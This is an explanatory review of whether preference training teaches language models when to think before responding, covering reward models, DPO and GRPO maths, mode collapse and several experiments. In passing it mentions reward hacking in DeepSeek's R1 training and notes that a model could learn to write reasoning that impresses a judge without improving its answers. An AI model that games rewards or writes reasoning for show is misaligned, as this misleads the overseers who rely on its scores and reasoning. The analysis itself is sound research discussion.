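# Can general preference training teach a language model when to reason?

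## Preference training and the decision to reason

In preference training, developers train a language model to produce responses that people, or other AI models, judge to be better. This usually happens after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Many recent models can reason in writing before they respond, which helps a lot on some prompts but only slows the response on others.

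Suppose a user sends "hello" to a model that can reason before responding, then asks it for a weekly rota for five nurses, two of whom cannot work nights. The model answers the greeting immediately but writes several hundred words of trial and error before giving the rota. A program outside the model may have switched reasoning off for the greeting. Developers may have trained the model on greetings answered without reasoning, or rewarded reasoning only where it improved the response. Or the difference may have come from training on general judgements of which response was better, without anyone trying to teach the model when to reason. This section is about whether such training can produce the difference by itself, and what the model has learned if it does.

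*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes about 800,000 examples that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to fine-tune its reasoning model R1. The developers left out the reasoning for simple queries such as "hello", and had another model write short reasoning for sums such as "1 + 1 = ?". R1's quick reply to a greeting is therefore little evidence about whether preference training can teach a model when to reason.

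### From judgements to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractor-written demonstrations. They then sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The contractors also filled in a form about individual responses, with entries for overall quality, made-up facts and harmful advice. The form had no entry for whether the model had reasoned, and GPT-3 had no separate reasoning step to assess. A general preference signal is a judgement of a response's overall quality, with no separate score for reasoning.

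Rankings exist only for the responses that somebody ranked, and training needs a score for every new response. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The usual link between these numbers and the rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, then

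P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Fitting adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices the judges made. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, because only the difference between scores matters. The scores are also noisy, since the contractors employed by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time.

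The last step is policy optimisation, "policy" being the term in reinforcement learning for whatever rule selects an action. The model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards the responses that scored well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd text that scores highly and reads badly. The quantity to maximise therefore includes a penalty for drift:

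average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from narrowing to a few high-scoring responses. The penalty also limits any change in how often the model reasons. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, explains that the score normally applies to the whole response, so training treats all the tokens (the word fragments a model generates one by one) as a single action.

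Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can train on preferences without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the fact that the best possible policy under the formula above determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The ranked pairs can therefore train the language model directly. For each pair, DPO compares how much more probable the model being trained makes each response than the starting model did. It then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments where the model has the order wrong. The standard version uses a fixed collection of pairs, so it can teach only the contrasts in that collection.

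Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to sampling outputs from the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, sampled 64 outputs for each prompt and scored each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four outputs score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two good outputs receive +1 and become more probable, and the two poor ones receive −1. If only the good outputs began with reasoning, the update makes reasoning more probable on that prompt, even though the scoring doesn't explicitly reward it. This is the basic reason to think that a general signal might train the decision to reason.

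A language model can judge responses in place of a person. For the preference part of R1's training, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It trained the reward model for helpfulness on about 66,000 pairs. It also matched the preferred and rejected responses for length across the dataset, because judges tend to favour long ones.

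Verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, are an alternative to preference rewards. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same textbook, contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where somebody has to judge clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of the primes below 20, where a program gives a reward of 1 if it finds 77 and 0 otherwise. Most of the large gains in reasoning have come from verifiable rewards. Many models are trained with both kinds. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without its responses getting better. A finding about a model trained with both kinds of reward is weak evidence about preference training unless the researchers separated their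 effects.

### Thinking, and how a model skips it

Thinking here means text that a model generates to reason before it responds, and a direct response is one given without thinking. Developers usually hide the thinking from the user, and often from the judge too. DeepSeek scored R1's helpfulness on only the final part of its output, but scored its safety on the thinking as well. When the judge receives only the final response, thinking can raise the score only by improving that response.

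Alibaba's Qwen3 models write their thinking in a block between an opening and a closing marker, and leave the block empty when they skip thinking. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a mix of examples with full and empty blocks, together with flags that let a user request either. A developer can also turn thinking off in software. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that this setting puts an empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there. A direct response produced this way doesn't reflect a decision by the model about whether to reason.

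When a model is free to choose whether to think, a single token can determine the choice. *AdaThinking-E* (2026), a study of document understanding from the Chinese company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses the probabilities at that token to measure how settled the choice is. A near-even split between thinking and not thinking means that the model has no firm policy yet. The thinking rate, measured over many prompts, is the share on which a model thinks when it is free not to.

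A model can reason in its visible response without using a thinking block, so counting empty blocks can miss reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model wrote more than 9,000 tokens per answer and checked its own steps, all in the visible response.

Papers on this topic often conflate three choices: whether to think, how long to think, and when to stop. This section is mainly about the first. Length can be set in advance, as a budget or a mode, whereas the decision to stop recurs at every point in the reasoning. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) combines the first two choices by training a model whose first generated token selects no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned from verifiable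 rewards alone, separates them. Its prompt template required the model to reason first, and part of the reward depended on putting the reasoning between the right markers, so the model had no choice about whether to think. It could still vary how long it thought, and the average length rose steadily during training even though length was not rewarded.

### Where a decision comes from and what it follows

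Here, a behaviour is emergent if no label, reward term or data selection in training targeted it. *DeepSeek-R1* applies the word to the self-checking that appeared in R1-Zero's reasoning, which seems fair by this definition. R1-Zero's use of reasoning was not itself emergent, since the template and the reward both required it. Preference training also has a well-documented emergent effect. Lambert notes that early systems trained on human preferences drifted towards longer responses, for marginal gains in the rankings. A general signal can therefore change behaviour that nobody targeted, though in this case the change was hardly an improvement.

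The decision to think can also be trained directly, rather than left to emerge, using a label, reward term or data selection aimed at that choice. R1's greetings are an example of data selection. *Ada-RS* (2026) also selects data, filtering training samples by a score that accounts for efficiency. This sharply reduced how often Qwen3-8B thought before calling software tools. Plain DPO with a simple way of generating pairs had left the same model thinking every time. Thinking on every prompt, or on none, is called collapse when training drives a model to it. The DPO result is an early warning about preference training, though it comes from one model and one method of making pairs.

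Once a model can decide whether to think, its decision can respond to the benefit of thinking and to the penalty for it in training. The benefit, for one model and one prompt, is the expected quality with thinking minus the expected quality without it. This is not the same as difficulty. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that thinking raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 53.4 to 67.0 but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 58.6 to 54.0 on the same test. The questions were hard for both models, but on average thinking helped only the larger one. The penalty is whatever the training signal subtracts for the tokens or time that thinking takes.

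A benefit-tracking policy decides whether to reason based on the benefit and drawbacks of reasoning, and keeps doing so when the prompt is reworded. A cue-based heuristic relies on surface features that correlated with that benefit in training, such as numerals, prompt length or the word "prove". The two can look identical on familiar prompts.

How a behaviour was trained does not determine what triggers it, so all four combinations are possible. Direct training may well yield a benefit-tracking policy. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model that skipped thinking on up to 77.6 per cent of MATH-500, a fairly easy set of mathematics problems, and thought more often on the harder AIME problems. A benefit-tracking policy would do that, but a model that had only learned what competition problems look like might do much the same.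 Distinguishing the two requires tests that change the cues while holding the benefit fixed. Direct training can also yield a heuristic. Examples like R1's greetings could teach a model to skip thinking whenever a message opens with "hello", even if the nurses' rota comes next.

Emergent decisions can also be either heuristic or benefit-tracking. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to assign diagnosis codes to tumours. Afterwards the models no longer thought about such questions, even in thinking mode. The training was ordinary supervised learning aimed at correct codes, and the models most likely learned a heuristic of responding directly to questions in that form. An emergent benefit-tracking policy, the remaining combination, would show that preference training can teach a model when to reason. A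 model with such a policy would have learned it only from judgements of finished responses. It would think about a rota whether the user sent a neat list of constraints or a rambling complaint about staffing, and it would answer directly when a message full of figures asked only for a change of font.

### Why the answer matters

Thinking costs money and takes time, and a model that always thinks incurs both even when a user only says hello. Before fine-tuning, thinking made Qwen3 models more than 100 times slower on the tumour codes, and often less accurate. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a small gain for Qwen3-32B, from 0.961 to 0.976 on an exact-match measure, but left thinking off in its main experiments because the gain did not justify the computing cost and delay.

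Skipping reasoning can also hurt performance. In the test of 3D reasoning, another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 52.0 without thinking and 64.4 with it. A user who cannot see the thinking may be unable to tell that the model skipped it, because a wrong direct response can be as fluent as a right one.

Developers cannot write a training signal for every choice a model will face, including whether to reason, ask the user a question, search for information or decline to answer. If general preference training teaches a model to make these choices according to their benefits, developers can rely on it for some of them. If it teaches heuristics instead, the choices will look sound on prompts like those in training but may fail without warning when users phrase things differently. A developer who never trained the decision may have no test that would catch the failure.

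## What the training objective rewards

Preference training maximizes the average score minus a drift penalty. This objective has no term for thinking, but it still affects how often a model thinks. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates the direction of this effect. It treats the model as choosing between two modes on each prompt.

### One prompt

For a prompt x, let D(x) be the benefit of thinking and c(x) its price, both in units of the reward model's score. Let p(x) be the probability that the model thinks, p0 that probability before training, and b the strength of the drift penalty (β in the earlier formula). Suppose training can't change what the model writes in either mode, only how often it uses each. The part of the objective that depends on p is then

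p(D − c) − b[p log(p/p0) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p0))]

The bracket is the KL divergence for a choice between two options. Setting the slope to zero gives the best value of p:

logit p = logit p0 + (D − c)/b

Here logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of thinking. Training therefore multiplies those odds by exp((D − c)/b). This is a special case of a standard result. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses that result to work out which outputs training favours, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general result in a few lines.

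For a model that starts out thinking half the time, the formula gives these probabilities of thinking after training:

| Benefit D | b = 0.1, no price | b = 0.1, price 0.05 | b = 0.01, no price | b = 0.01, price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 0.4 higher than another wins about 60 per cent of comparisons, while one that scores 0.02 higher wins 50.5 per cent, a difference few judges would notice. A 0.02 benefit from thinking hardly changes the model's behaviour under the stronger drift penalty. Under the weaker one, it raises the probability of thinking to 0.88, and a small penalty for thinking lowers that probability to 0.05.

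GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about outputs in general: small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty leaves effectively one solution. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for training on verifiable rewards. If the gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a drift penalty prevents collapse because every option keeps some probability. This is also correct, but the remaining probability can be negligible. In the bottom row with b = 0.01 and no price, a direct response keeps a probability of about four in a billion billion, too low for it ever to be sampled in practice.

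A good policy would never think before answering "hello", so a probability of thinking near 0 or 1 on a single prompt is not collapse. Plain GRPO did cause collapse in *AdaThinking-E*, where the model stopped thinking altogether. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards extremes to maximising average reward itself, and the drift penalty only resists that pressure.

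The formula's weakest assumption is that the responses in each mode stay fixed. Suppose direct responses always score 0, while responses after thinking score +0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half. The average benefit of thinking is zero. But training can make the better thinking responses more common, and with b = 0.1 the full optimum has the model thinking on 79 per cent of attempts, because the odds of thinking are multiplied by the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), about 3.8. Training can change direct responses too. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that when researchers trained hybrid models only in the mode without thinking, much of the gain in accuracy came from reasoning that had moved into the direct responses. This would shrink the benefit of thinking during training, so a policy fitted to the original benefit would be out of date.

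### Harmless thinking

Without a thinking penalty, the formula can lower the probability of thinking only where D is negative, so training never discourages harmless thinking. If thinking about a greeting doesn't change the reply, a model that starts out thinking on 95 per cent of greetings stays at 95 per cent, however weak the drift penalty b is. With a thinking penalty of 0.05, the rate falls to 92 per cent when b is 0.1 and to 11 per cent when b is 0.01.

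Even when thinking brings no benefit, training may change how often a model does it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO on verifiable rewards without a drift penalty in *Rate or Fate?* and found that, among equally good kinds of output, the one with the highest starting probability eventually takes over. If thinking and direct responses behave like two such kinds, a model that starts out thinking before it answers most greetings could end up doing so for nearly all of them.

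Even in the columns with no penalty for thinking, the thinking rate varies between prompts, from 0.50 to 0.98 when b is 0.1. So a thinking rate that rises with the benefit doesn't show that a model takes the compute used by thinking into account. Thinking can become rarer than it was at the start only if it makes some responses worse or something penalizes it.

Thinking makes some responses worse, though perhaps not by much. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses with thinking and 16 without for every problem in MATH-500, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs. Responses without thinking were slightly more accurate on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and about as accurate on the next two. If thinking lowered the average reward by 0.01, training would reduce the probability of thinking from 0.50 to only 0.48 with b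 = 0.1, or to 0.27 with b = 0.01. The loss could be larger with general preferences, for instance if thinking about a casual message made the reply stiff or too long, but a mathematics test can't show that.

Penalising reasoning is more dependable. Zhang and colleagues trained on the accuracy of final answers, a verifiable reward, and added a fixed bonus for responding directly. The bonus acts as a penalty on reasoning, because their method favours a direct response only when the loss of accuracy is smaller than the bonus. They used no drift penalty, so the ideal policy switches almost completely from direct responses to reasoning once the gain in accuracy exceeds the bonus.

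A per-token penalty, by contrast, mainly discourages long reasoning and has almost no effect on brief, pointless reasoning. At 0.01 per thousand tokens, 5,000 tokens of thinking about a rota incur a penalty of 0.05, while 300 tokens of thinking about a greeting incur 0.003. With b = 0.1, the smaller penalty lowers the probability of thinking only from 0.50 to 0.49.

### Many prompts, one set of parameters

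So far each prompt has had its own probability of thinking, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. As *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* points out, those parameters also determine both the choice of mode and the response that follows. A crude model of the sharing, again only an illustration, is

logit p(x) = a + w f(x)

where a is a general tendency to think, f(x) is a cue in the prompt (say, 1 if it contains numerals and 0 if not) and w is the weight on that cue. Leaving out the drift penalty, a small training step changes a in proportion to the average of p(1 − p)(D − c) over all prompts. It changes w in proportion to the average of p(1 − p)(D − c)f(x).

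Suppose 90 out of 100 prompts are small talk, where thinking has no benefit, and the other ten are scheduling problems, where its benefit is 0.4. At first, the model thinks half the time on every prompt. With no penalty for thinking, the average benefit is 0.04, so a rises and the model thinks more on small talk as well. With a penalty c of 0.05, the average of D − c is −0.01, so a falls. By itself, this makes thinking less likely even on the scheduling problems, where the benefit far exceeds the penalty. If training could adjust only a, the model would end up thinking on every prompt without the penalty and on none with it.

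The cue makes a selective policy possible. Suppose numerals appear in all ten scheduling problems and in five of the small-talk prompts. The scheduling problems push w up by 10 × 0.35 and the five exceptions push it down by 5 × 0.05, for a net push of 3.25. Because the weight rises, the model thinks more on the exceptions too. A feature that picked out exactly the ten scheduling problems would get a push of 3.5, which is only slightly stronger. Longer training might separate the two features if the exceptions stay in the data. If numerals had appeared only in scheduling problems, the objective would not have favored the more precise feature. Training on a correct signal can therefore still produce a cue-based heuristic.

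Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, work out a fuller version for models that first pick a reasoning strategy and then carry it out. In their theory, a preference learned on training prompts carries over to a new prompt in proportion to how much the prompts' features overlap. For example, the two strategies could be thinking and responding directly. If training raises the probability of thinking on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.98, a new prompt with half the overlap gets half the change in log odds, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, whether or not thinking helps there. The theory assumes that features are fixed and don't overlap between training prompts, which isn't true of real models.

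Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence of such spillover between outputs. They estimated how an update on one solution changes the probability of another solution to the same problem. Among Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, pairs that used the same method reinforced each other much more than pairs that used different methods. Both papers concern verifiable rewards, but the spillover comes from shared parameters, so it should occur with preference rewards too.

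### When every sample thinks

The factor p(1 − p) in these updates matters most when a model starts out almost always or almost never thinking. It is 0.25 when the model thinks half the time and about 0.001 when it thinks 99.9 per cent of the time. Rad and colleagues derive the same factor for GRPO's choice between good and bad solutions, and note that training can't change a probability that is exactly 0 or 1.

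If a model thinks 99.9 per cent of the time, 94 per cent of groups of 64 outputs contain no direct response. In these groups, GRPO can't compare thinking with responding directly. Every output begins with the same choice to think, and because the scores relative to the group average sum to zero, the updates to the probability of that choice cancel. Versions that weight tokens by the length of the output leave a small remainder, but it contains no information about direct responses. In DPO, the cancellation is exact when both responses in a pair think, because the probability of choosing to think drops out of the comparison. As one baseline, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to favour short outputs. This cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output length by 17.5 per cent across three sets of mathematics problems, but the model still thought on every problem.

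Zhang and colleagues solved this by forcing the first token in training, so that half the samples include reasoning and half don't. *When2Think* (2026) also gives the two modes equal chances during training and lets the model choose only afterwards. Forced sampling selects data to teach the choice, so a policy learned this way isn't emergent. For the choice to emerge from a general preference signal, the starting model must already reason on some prompts and answer directly on similar ones, or the preference pairs must happen to contain both kinds of response.

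When the samples do vary, GRPO has a different problem, because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If two thinking outputs score 0.52 and two direct ones score 0.50, they receive +1 and −1 after normalisation, just as they would if the scores were 0.90 and 0.50. Noise within each mode weakens the effect, but where scores hardly vary, a tiny benefit from thinking can push the model towards it as strongly as a large one. When all the answers are correct, a tiny penalty for thinking can push the model just as strongly towards answering directly.

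### What the judge sees

A training signal can penalize thinking for the delay and tokens it adds only if the judge observes them. A judge who receives only finished responses, side by side, sees neither, so the penalty is zero and the previous paragraphs' points about harmless thinking apply. The signal also measures the benefit of thinking as the judge perceives it. If thinking makes responses longer, judges' preference for length raises D even without any improvement in quality.

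A judge who also reads the reasoning can reward or punish it for its own sake. If v is the size of that effect, the formula becomes logit p = logit p0 + (D + v − c)/b. Suppose thinking leaves the response unchanged, but the judge finds visible reasoning reassuring, so v = 0.1. With b = 0.1 and no penalty for thinking (c = 0), the probability of thinking rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the judge instead finds the reasoning tedious and v = −0.1, the probability falls to 0.27. Tedium could stand in for a penalty because it tends to grow with length, but it reflects the judge's patience for reading rather than the time or money that thinking uses. The judge's reaction also shapes the reasoning itself, so a model could learn to write reasoning that impresses the judge but does little to improve the response.

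User behaviour can show how much people mind waiting without anyone having to ask them, for example when they give up on a slow reply or switch to a faster model. The router in ChatGPT, which chooses a model for each message, is the best-known system that learns from such behaviour. This signal would also usefully vary with the request, since a ten-second wait may annoy a user who typed "hello" but be welcome to one who asked for a rota. But the signal is hard to interpret. A user may leave because the reply was slow, or because it was good and the task is finished. Users who send hard problems may also be more patient to begin with, which would make delays seem more acceptable for prompts written in their style, even when the question is easy.

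### Why reward can produce thinking at all

The calculations above assume a model that can already think and already benefits from it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) present a more general theory in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. To this they add thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes the agent's thought state but not the outside world, and it brings no reward. At each step the agent either thinks or acts. For language models, they count text as thought if it does not affect how the response is evaluated. This fits the case where the thinking is hidden and a judge sees only the response.

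The analysis makes three formal assumptions. First, each thought leads to one definite thought state. Second, no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent could think forever to put off a loss. Third, the agent can reach some positive reward from every state. The analysis also assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, and it discounts future rewards by the same factor γ for each step, whether the agent thinks or acts.

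The best possible policy in this setting never thinks. Thinking for k steps before acting multiplies the eventual reward by γ to the power k, so the agent would do better to take the same action at once. Thinking can still appear during learning, while the policy is imperfect. Hanna and Corrado prove that if an improvement step replaces an action with a thought, the existing policy must have a higher value in the resulting thought state than in the current one. With γ = 0.9 and a value of 0.5 without thinking, a single thought has to raise the value above about 0.56 to offset the discount.

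Their smallest example is a corridor of ten positions and an agent with two thought states. At first, the agent walks away from the goal in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch thought states first and then walk. After four rounds, it moves directly when near the goal and still thinks when far away. After ten, it never thinks, because it has learned the right moves in both states.

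In a second experiment, the agent learned from samples and kept thinking as it trained. It moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the symbols A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it imitated a player that headed for the bottom right corner after A and the top left after B. It then had to visit both corners in that order, with a reward of 1 for success and no reward for using symbols. Agents without pretraining learned nothing. Pretrained agents learned much faster if they could use the symbols. Pretrained agents that couldn't use them also made progress, because a few moves in one direction could trigger the same habit of heading for a corner.

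At first, about 30 per cent of the agent's actions were thoughts. The share fell during training and settled at about 15 per cent, or roughly two thoughts in a 14-step episode. A trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. So a reward for success alone can make thinking useful and also reduce it. The set-up may partly explain the reduction, because a stray symbol could send the agent to the wrong corner, which made surplus thinking harmful. There was also only one task, so the agent never had to decide which tasks to think about.

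Hanna and Corrado asked 11 language models to add five four-digit numbers. No model got more than 7.2 per cent right when it had to answer at once. With partial sums written into the prompt, accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent. The researchers supplied the correct partial sums themselves, so the test shows that good thoughts would help these models, but not that the models would have produced them.

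The implied penalty on thinking does not carry over well to preference training, which usually scores the finished response as a whole, without discounting for length. With no discount (γ = 1), the proof that the best policy never thinks fails, because thinking before acting earns just as much as acting immediately, as in the earlier calculation. Discounting a reward model's scores would create another problem, because only the differences between those scores are meaningful. A response that scores −2 would earn more the longer the model delayed it, but adding ten points to every score would reward responding sooner instead.

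### The value of computation

The idea that an agent should weigh the gain from thinking against its cost is much older than language models. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalised it in 1991 as the value of computation, part of a theory they called rational metareasoning. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's best choice after computing, minus the cost. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and act when no computation has a positive one. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

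VOC(c, b) = E[max E[U(a′) | b′] − max E[U(a) | b]] − cost(c)

In this formula, c is a computation, b is the agent's beliefs before the computation, b′ is its beliefs afterward, and U(a) is the value of an action a. The symbols c and b had different meanings earlier.

Suppose an agent has two draft rotas, with expected values of 0.6 and 0.5. Checking the first has a 30 per cent chance of revealing an error that makes it worthless, and otherwise raises its expected value to 0.86. Without the check, the agent uses the first rota and expects 0.6. With the check, it can switch to the second rota if it finds an error, so it expects 0.75. The check therefore gains 0.15, and is worth doing if the time and computation it uses are worth less than that. If the second rota were worthless, the check would gain nothing, because no result could lead to a better choice. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999),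 which summarises a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, lists this as one of two cases where computation is pointless. The other is when the time taken loses more value than the computation gains.

D − c is close to the value of computation for a whole stretch of thinking, except that the value of computation is what the agent expects beforehand and D is what happens on average. A benefit-tracking policy has to predict D from the prompt before it does any thinking.

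*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the problem as an MDP in which the states are the agent's beliefs and every computation has an explicit penalty. The best policy in this MDP can include thinking, whereas in a thought MDP it never does, because the theory allows the ideal agent to know the right action in every state. A language model can't store a good direct response to every prompt, so thinking may stay worthwhile for prompts that need working out, however long training lasts. Hanna and Corrado leave the study of agents with limited capacity to future work.

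De Sabbata and colleagues trained a model with a reward for the value of its computation, measured as how much a chain of reasoning raised the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. For each question they sampled four chains, kept those with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model on them. On science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5 per cent accuracy with 146 tokens per response. The same model trained only on whether its answers were correct got 61.9 per cent with 215 tokens. Because the reward needs a known answer and explicitly penalises tokens, this is direct training and not evidence about general preferences.

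Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, whose training had included human feedback, offers a more suggestive comparison. Its responses averaged 270 tokens, and De Sabbata and colleagues found that it did not effectively adapt their length to whether a question needed reasoning. That version had also learned from a large amount of written reasoning, so preference training may not be the cause. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) criticizes the method for a different reason, arguing that it makes better use of reasoning the model already has but adds no new metacognitive component, such as one that monitors the reasoning.

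The theory also fits language models imperfectly. A rational agent can ignore a computation that turns out to be useless, so it never expects thinking to leave it worse off, leaving aside the time and compute it uses. But a language model's response depends on everything it has already generated, including its mistakes, so thinking can make the response worse. This may help preference training, because harmful thinking is one of the few things that can teach a model restraint when the training signal doesn't reflect time or compute.

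Another difficulty is that a model trained on preferences could stop using its thinking block and reason just as much in the response. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on AIME problems with thinking switched off and 11,394 with it on. Hanna and Corrado's theorems about thought do not apply to reasoning in the visible response if the judge reads it, because their definition makes it an ordinary action.

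## Experiments that train thinking on preference rewards

Training on a judge's verdicts can change how a model thinks even if the judge sees only the finished responses, because thoughts that lead to better responses become more common. Two research groups have built training methods on this principle, and each compared its thinking models with matched models that responded directly.

### Judging thoughts by their responses

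Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had learned to respond directly. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization, began by prompting the model to think. A generic prompt asked for a thought process followed by a response, while a more specific one required a draft response and an evaluation of it before the final version.

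The model generated eight outputs for each instruction. The researchers removed the thoughts and gave the responses to a judge, usually a reward model called ArmoRM. They then paired the outputs with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, restored the thoughts, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They ran this cycle up to four times, with 5,000 new instructions each time.

Before training, thinking lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with reference responses. The model won 24.9 per cent of comparisons when it responded directly, 17.3 per cent with the generic thought prompt and 16.4 per cent with the specific one. After three rounds of training, the model with the specific prompt won 52.5 per cent. A model trained to respond directly, using the same instructions and judge, peaked at 48.4 per cent, so most of the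 improvement came from preference training in general and about four points came from thinking. After a fourth round, the thinking model's score fell to 50.8 per cent.

The advantage also depended on the training set-up. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests, the best thinking model won 37.3 per cent of comparisons and the best direct model won 33.2 per cent. But in all three set-ups with the generic prompt, the thinking model was behind the direct one after four rounds. The gap was 8.9 points when the judge was a larger language model that compared responses in pairs.

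Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*, used a similar signal with reinforcement learning, in a method they call RL with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT). They first fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a written plan followed by a response. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real chatbot users, using the Skywork reward model to score responses. Each thinking model had a counterpart that answered directly, trained the same way but with the plans deleted from its fine-tuning examples.

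The table gives average scores on three chat tests (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2) before and after GRPO.

| Starting model | Direct, before | Thinking, before | Direct, after | Thinking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

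Responses after thinking scored higher than direct responses in every comparison with GRPO. Training widened the gap for the two Instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions, but narrowed it for the other two because their direct responses improved more. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.2 on chat both with and without thinking.

The gains from thinking did not depend on Gemini's examples. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran GRPO on the two base models without fine-tuning them first, and described the format only in the prompt. The scores were lower, but they were still higher with thinking than without it, at 15.6 versus 9.8 for Llama and 29.0 versus 23.5 for Qwen.

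### What training did to the thoughts

Neither group scored the thoughts, but training changed them. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, thoughts written with the generic prompt shrank from an average of 815 characters to 314 over four rounds, and those written with the specific prompt from 2,125 to 1,494. The researchers penalised long responses but not long thoughts. Shorter thoughts may have led to better responses. Wu and colleagues describe cases in which the model went through several rounds of drafting and evaluation, then gave a wrong answer or none. The penalty on responses may also have shortened the thoughts, since a thought that contains a draft gets shorter when the response does.

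When Bhaskar and colleagues used RLMT to train Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning it first, the model's thoughts and responses both became longer as training went on. The RLMT objective has no term for length, so this growth was emergent, as was the shrinkage in the earlier experiment. Preference rewards can therefore lengthen or shorten a model's thinking without anyone intending it.

The models trained by Wu and colleagues don't seem to have learned to think longest where thinking helped most. Their thoughts were longest for research, art and writing, and shorter for conversation, language, mathematics and general knowledge. Yet mathematics was among the categories where thinking helped most consistently, as was language and translation. Thought length may have depended more on how much the models had to write than on how much they had to work out.

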